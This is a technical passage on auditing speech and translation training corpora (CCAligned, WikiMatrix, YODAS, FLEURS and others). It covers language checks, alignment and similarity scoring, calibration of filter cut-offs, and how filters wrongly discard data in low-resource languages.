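| WikiMatrix | 24% | 51% | 19 of 20 |

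Languages with more data also have better data, so a random sample of a whole collection overstates the quality of the data for smaller languages. Figures that weight every language equally underestimate the quality of the full collections, because Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately chose many of the smallest languages. Earlier evaluators of CCAligned reported a precision above 90%, but they checked only six languages and judged whether whole documents matched, not individual sentences.

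Many of the bad WikiMatrix pairs looked like translations. One English sentence says that Boris Johnson is prime minister of the UK, while its Dutch partner says that Mark Rutte is prime minister of the Netherlands. Kreutzer and colleagues warn that such pairs may encourage models to invent facts, though they did not train a model to test this. For 21 languages, they compared their quality scores with the results of a translation model trained on similar data. Translation quality had a rank correlation of 0.44 with data quality, 0.66 with the amount of data and 0.73 with the product of the two, which estimates the number of good pairs.

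*Quality at a Glance* also tested whether people can audit a corpus in a language they don't know. On CCAligned, non-speakers agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time about whether a line was correct. That is good enough to recognise a corpus that is mostly faulty, but not to measure a fault rate of 3%, because the raters' own mistakes would outnumber the faults.

More recent audits show that the problem persists. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, examined corpora for Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland. The NLLB translation collection lists 8.7 million Lombard–English pairs, but only one of the 100 they sampled was usable. By the Wilson formula, the whole collection could contain between about 15,000 and 475,000 usable pairs. In WikiMatrix, 25% of their Lombard–English sample was usable, whereas Kreutzer and colleagues had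 found 12%. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, so the raters probably applied different standards.

Test data need auditing too. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) used web-crawled pairs as reference translations and checked a sample of 50 only afterwards. The sample contained text in the wrong language and corrupted characters. Three of the 50 pairs (6%) had severe problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 16%. Researchers who measure hallucination against such references will sometimes count an error in the reference as an error by the model.

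*Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (Lau, Chen and colleagues, 2025) audited three public speech collections that are far more carefully made than web captions. Native speakers of about 40 languages reviewed 100 sentences per language, and programs measured properties such as the share of each recording that contains speech. VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament recordings, did well. In FLEURS, less than half of the Danish audio registered as speech, often because the speaker was too far from the microphone. None of the FLEURS prompts labelled as Hong Kong Cantonese were in written Cantonese, and about 90% were in Standard Written Chinese, which is based on Mandarin.

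In *MOSEL*, Gaido, Papi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 950,000 hours of openly licensed speech in the official languages of the European Union. Nearly half of it came from one collection, YouTube-Commons. When they inspected that collection by hand, they found wrong language labels, inaccurate transcripts and videos that contained only music. They don't say how common each fault was, so anyone using the collection would still need to audit it.

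### Language, repetition and length

The easiest checks don't require judging whether a text fits its source. For example, an auditor can use one program to identify the language of the audio and another to identify the language of the text, then flag pairs where the two differ.

Skipping this step can leave very large errors in a corpus. Chen and colleagues took each video's language in YODAS v3 from its YouTube label, because identifying the language from the speech would have taken too many resources. By those labels, Arabic and Welsh are the largest languages, with about 25,000 hours each, ahead of Japanese with 21,000 and English with 17,000. Welsh has fewer than a million speakers, so most of that audio is probably mislabeled, as it was in Whisper's corpus. Listening to 100 of the Welsh clips would show whether it is.

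Gaido and colleagues checked the Maltese part of VoxPopuli by using Whisper large-v3 to identify the language of each clip. It labelled only 77% of the clips as Maltese and 10% as English. Checking by hand, they confirmed that the clips labelled Maltese were Maltese, but found that some labelled Italian or Arabic were too. They removed all 23% with another label, accepting the loss of some good clips. This matters for hallucination because they had set Whisper's language to Maltese for every clip when generating the transcripts, so English speech could be transcribed as invented Maltese.

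The next step is to count how many different sources share each target, and how many different targets each source has. Both patterns caused hallucinations in the experiments with planted pairs. The counts should cover the 30-second segments the model trains on, since a credit can recur in videos whose full transcripts differ. Ngo and colleagues also compared every caption line with the one before it, which finds repetition within a transcript. A high count only suggests a problem, so the auditor has to listen to some of the clips paired with each common phrase.

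Frequency lists also reveal annotators' notes left in the text after cleaning. In *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), the Dholuo transcripts still contained the marker "cs" after processing. The first cleaned Kalenjin corpus contained similar markers, along with short labels that made the model more likely to output fluent text nobody had spoken. The developers found both problems only when they evaluated the model.

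Finding repeated audio is harder than finding repeated text. When Petrocheilos and colleagues looked for test recordings that had leaked into their training data, two measures of acoustic similarity produced many false matches, thousands in one case, because meetings tend to sound alike. When they compared the raw waveforms, allowing for timing differences of up to half a second, they found no duplicates among 227 clips.

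The length check divides the number of words by the duration and flags implausibly fast or slow speaking rates. Five words over 30 seconds is ten words a minute, which suggests either a partial transcript or a credit over music. The duration should include only the parts with speech. Lau and colleagues found that 48% of the 21 hours of Taiwanese Southern Min audio in Common Voice was speech and the rest was mostly silence around short prompts. Using the full duration there would halve the apparent speaking rate and flag many correct pairs. The equivalent check for translation uses the ratio of the two sentences' lengths, which differs between language pairs.

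### Scoring how well the two sides match

Forced alignment takes the transcript as given and measures how well it fits the audio. A recogniser trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC) gives a probability, for each short slice of audio, to every character and to a "blank" that stands for no new character. A program then finds the most probable path through the slices that spells out the transcript. *TID System for Speech-COSER Challenge 2026* (2026) scores each segment by the average log-probability along that path:

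$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid X),$$

where $a_t$ is the character or blank at slice $t$ of recording $X$. A typical probability of 0.9 per slice gives a score of about −0.1, and 0.1 gives −2.3. The developers used the score on a set of recorded Spanish speech in which a manual check had found text assigned to the neighbouring segment, partial transcripts and drifting boundaries between speakers.

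Averaging the score over a whole clip can hide a short stretch of text that nobody spoke. If 29 seconds of a clip score −0.1 and one second scores −5, the whole clip scores −0.26. The problem can be worse when a credit is paired with music. Suppose the music lasts ten seconds, or 500 slices, and the credit has 20 characters. The path can place each character in a single slice, with a log-probability of perhaps −8, and fill the other 480 slices with highly probable blanks. The average over all the slices is then about −0.3, which looks like a good match, but the average over only the slices that contain characters is −8. An auditor looking for the causes of hallucination should therefore use the character-only average, or the score of the worst few words.

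For translations, a multilingual network such as LASER turns each sentence into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

*MudawanSn* (2026) describes a hand-checked corpus of 1,271 Wolof–Arabic pairs with an average similarity of 0.75. Its makers sent the roughly 50 pairs below 0.60 for another review. Only 27% of pairs reached 0.80, so a cut-off of 0.80 borrowed from another language pair would discard most of the correct translations. Similarity scores also change little when details differ. For example, the sentences about Boris Johnson and Mark Rutte have the same structure and topic, and WikiMatrix, which was mined with LASER, includes them as a translation pair.

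Comparing the uploaded transcript with a machine transcript gives a word error rate (WER) for each pair. Ngo and colleagues reject whole documents with a WER above 50% and segments with a WER above 70%. The document test mainly finds subtitles that belong to another recording, but it can also reject a good transcript that differs from the machine transcript in many small ways. The segment test lets them recover well-matched passages from a transcript that is poorly aligned elsewhere.

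The types of difference between the uploaded text and a machine transcript are more informative than the total. With the uploaded text as the reference, deletions are words that appear only in the upload and may not have been spoken. Insertions are words that appear only in the machine transcript and may have been left out of the upload. Unrelated text of about the right length shows up mainly as substitutions, so auditors can't rely on deletions alone.

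For summaries and table descriptions, an auditor can check each target sentence with an entailment model, as Obaid ul Islam and colleagues did for chart summaries. The lowest sentence score is more useful than the average, for the same reason as in forced alignment, but entailment models often make mistakes. General language models can do a similar job, but their results vary. *UPRPRC* (2025) describes a corpus of United Nations documents for which, at one setting of the alignment program, ChatGLM3 accepted 99.0% of the alignments, Qwen2 98.1% and GPT-4 94.1%, implying error rates of about 1% to 6%. Changing the program's setting moved each model's figure by less than 0.4 points, so the estimated error rate depended far more on the choice of model than on the setting.

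The researchers then had people label 100 pairs. If bad alignments are as rare as those rates suggest, the sample contains only about one to six, too few to measure how many each model misses. A better test would add deliberately mismatched pairs.

Lists of known hallucinations are best used to flag suspect transcripts. Gaido and colleagues flagged machine transcripts that contained loops, very long strings of characters, or a single common word such as "Děkuji", the Czech for "thank you". They knew that some of the single-word transcripts were correct. They kept the flagged clips in the release and published the flags, so that users can decide which clips to remove and other researchers can check the decisions.

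In the last step, people check the sources, starting with those where they can remove the most bad data. Radford and colleagues don't give the formula they used to combine error rate and size, but a simple choice is to multiply the two. A website with 2,000 hours and a 60% error rate then scores 1,200 and is checked before one with 50 hours and a 90% error rate, which scores 45. Difficult speech can also cause a high error rate, so someone still has to listen to a source before removing it.

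### Setting a cut-off

Most of these scores have no natural cutoff between good and bad pairs. Petrocheilos and colleagues found this when they filtered Greek speech with UTMOS, which predicts how listeners would rate a recording's quality. Developers of English speech synthesis commonly discard anything below 3.0. That cutoff would have discarded 98.7% of the Greek audio, including the professionally recorded FLEURS test set.

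To find a better limit, the team scored recordings that they already knew to be usable.

| Reference recordings | Median quality score |
|---|---|
| Volunteers' English recordings | 3.35 |
| Clean Greek read speech | 2.72 |
| Clean English read speech | 2.43 |
| Greek business meetings | 1.83 |

The team set the limit at 1.30, below the score of the noisiest meeting speech they considered legitimate. This discarded 10.6% of the audio and kept almost 70 times as much as the standard limit would have. They chose the limit from the reference recordings; an earlier section wrongly said they lowered it until it removed 10.6%. The team says the program underrates Greek and real-world speech, but the language cannot be the whole problem, because clean English read speech scored lower than clean Greek.

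They calibrated forced alignment in the same way, with a separate limit for each language:

$$\tau = 1.5 \times P_{95}(X_{\text{anchor}}),$$

where $X_{\text{anchor}}$ holds the scores of clean read speech and $P_{95}$ is the value that 95% of them stay below. If that value is 2.0, the program drops pairs that score above 3.0. The formula works for a score that rises as the match gets worse. It would not work unchanged for the average log-probability, which is negative and falls.

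To measure how many bad pairs a limit will remove, an auditor needs known bad pairs as well as good reference recordings, which only show how many good pairs the limit will keep. The auditor can easily make bad pairs by swapping transcripts between recordings, delaying captions by five seconds, appending a sentence to a correct transcript, or putting a subtitler's credit over music. Running the filter on 1,000 pairs of each kind gives a separate detection rate for each fault. A limit that catches 99% of swapped transcripts may catch few of the added sentences. Petrocheilos and colleagues do not report such a test for their alignment filter.

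Calibration also goes out of date as the data change. The previous release of YODAS needed an alignment filter, but the same filter mostly did harm on version 3. When Chen and colleagues used it to remove the worst-scoring 30%, the error rate rose from 17.2% to 21.8% in French and from 27.7% to 34.5% in Japanese. They still filtered by language, so the result supports dropping the alignment filter for this release, but not the language check.

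### When the checking model shares the corpus's errors

A program can find an error only if its own output differs from the bad target. Suppose a website posts a recogniser's output as its transcript, and the auditor compares it with a transcript from the same recogniser. The WER is zero, even if both contain the same invented sentence. Most of YODAS is now automatic subtitles, so this is likely to happen often.

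The same problem affects mined translations. WikiMatrix used LASER to choose its pairs, so nearly all of them will score well if an auditor measures them with LASER again. Those scores show only that the mining program worked as designed. Kreutzer and colleagues found that, averaged across languages, two-thirds of the pairs they checked were wrong. The similarity score was a more independent check in *MudawanSn* because people had translated the sentences.

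Ranking pairs or sources by a model's errors is less reliable when the model has trained on the same corpus, because it may have learned the corpus's mistakes. Tian and colleagues had an earlier model in the same family transcribe its own training data and removed the pairs with the highest character error rates. They acknowledge that this can discard good pairs, but it can also keep bad ones. If the model has learned to write a sign-off over closing music, music paired with that sign-off gets an error rate of zero, while music correctly paired with an empty target is counted as an error.

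Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Petrocheilos and colleagues compared transcripts from multiple recognisers, which should remove errors that only one of them makes. But all seven recognisers that Barański and colleagues tested invented some of the same phrases, so agreement on "thank you" is weak evidence that anyone said it. Before using a recogniser to check the data, an auditor can run it on recordings known to contain no speech. The recogniser's output can't confirm any phrase it produces on those recordings, so a person should listen to the clips where such a phrase matches the target.

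### What filters remove by mistake

A checking model that performs poorly in a language will reject good pairs in that language. *WorldSpeech* (2026), which describes 65,000 hours of speech in 76 languages, reports that the first recognisers for Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Sinhala matched only a fraction of the available audio to its text. The researchers had already verified that the right transcripts were there, so the missing hours were due to poor recognition.

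A single cut-off can also affect languages very differently. *EuroSpeech* (2025) reports how many hours of parliamentary speech remain at three limits on the character error rate between the official and machine transcripts.

| Language | Aligned hours | Kept below 30% | Kept below 20% | Kept below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 7,485 | 79% | 75% | 61% |
| Danish | 7,014 | 92% | 79% | 49% |
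| Lithuanian | 5,538 | 72% | 48% | 17% |

The strictest limit keeps 61% of the Croatian data but only 17% of the Lithuanian. These figures alone can't show whether the Lithuanian parliamentary transcripts are less accurate or the recogniser is weaker in Lithuanian. There is some evidence for the second explanation. On FLEURS, which has accurate transcripts of read sentences, Gaido and colleagues list Whisper large-v3's word error rate as 10.8% in Croatian, 12.0% in Danish and 23.7% in Lithuanian. If the recogniser behind EuroSpeech has a similar weakness, a strict limit removes many correct Lithuanian pairs.

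The same happens to varieties within a language. Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. Lau and colleagues tested a recogniser trained on Bokmål and got a WER of 23.8% on a mostly Bokmål test set and 49.1% on a mostly Nynorsk one. Deletion and insertion rates were similar on the two sets, and most of the extra substitutions were differences in spelling. If an auditor used this recogniser with Ngo and colleagues' 50% limit, it would reject a large share of accurately transcribed Nynorsk, and the remaining corpus would look cleaner because its WER would be lower.

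Filtering by language identification also discards good sentences. Kreutzer and colleagues applied a modern identifier to the CCAligned corpora in which less than half of the sentences were correct. The median share of sentences in the right language rose from 14% to 44%, but the filter discarded 77.5% of the good sentences. For Lingala, the share rose from 8% to 80%, but only about 3,000 sentences remained.

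Ranking pairs within each dataset avoids a shared score cut-off, but it removes the same percentage from every dataset, however many bad pairs each contains. When Tian and colleagues tested this on a group of recordings in languages such as Sundanese, dropping the worst-scoring 5% raised a small model's error rate from 30.7% to 46.0%, and dropping 25% raised it to 56.8%. Each figure comes from one small model, so the exact sizes of the increases are uncertain. Tian and colleagues still chose 5% as the standard for most datasets because it worked best overall.

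Auditors can detect these losses by reporting the share of pairs kept for each language, variety and type of audio. Where one group loses far more than others, a speaker of that language or variety should check 100 of its rejected pairs. If 80 of them are good, the filter is at fault. The full YODAS release covers 140 languages, but the cleaned data that Peng and colleagues used cover 75, a change that a count of hours alone would not show.

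Carefully curated pairs can still have a bias that no matching score detects. Signoroni and Rychlý found that every sampled pair in the Lombard part of FLORES+, a standard translation benchmark, was correctly translated, but about 60% of the text used western spelling systems and about 15% used eastern ones. The web-crawled corpora contained almost no usable eastern text. A model trained on such data may do badly on eastern Lombard even if every training pair is correct.

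### Auditing a closed corpus

Nobody outside the company can measure the rate of mismatches without access to the pairs. A rare name in the model's output can show that the corpus contained a certain kind of text, but not how many copies there were or how many similar clips had an empty target. Some bad pairs may also leave no visible trace in the model's output.

An outsider can also use the published description of each filter to work out which faults it would miss. Whisper's duplicate filter, for example, would miss subtitle credits. The outsider could then run the described filters on an open collection, most naturally OLMoASR's pool, and sample what remains. This would give an estimate of how well the filters work on similar data, though OpenAI's sources may have had different faults.

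Gaido and colleagues have also released Whisper's transcripts of 441,000 hours of speech. Anyone can count the stock phrases in them and listen to the matching audio. Doing so would audit data that developers may use to train the next model, but it would provide little direct evidence about the data that trained Whisper.

A company could answer most of the remaining questions without releasing any audio. It could publish how many speech-free segments have empty targets and how many have text, the most common of those texts, and how many hours each filter removed in each language. An independent auditor with temporary access to the corpus could draw the samples and confirm the counts. For Whisper, the segment counts would replace the invented numbers in the silence example.
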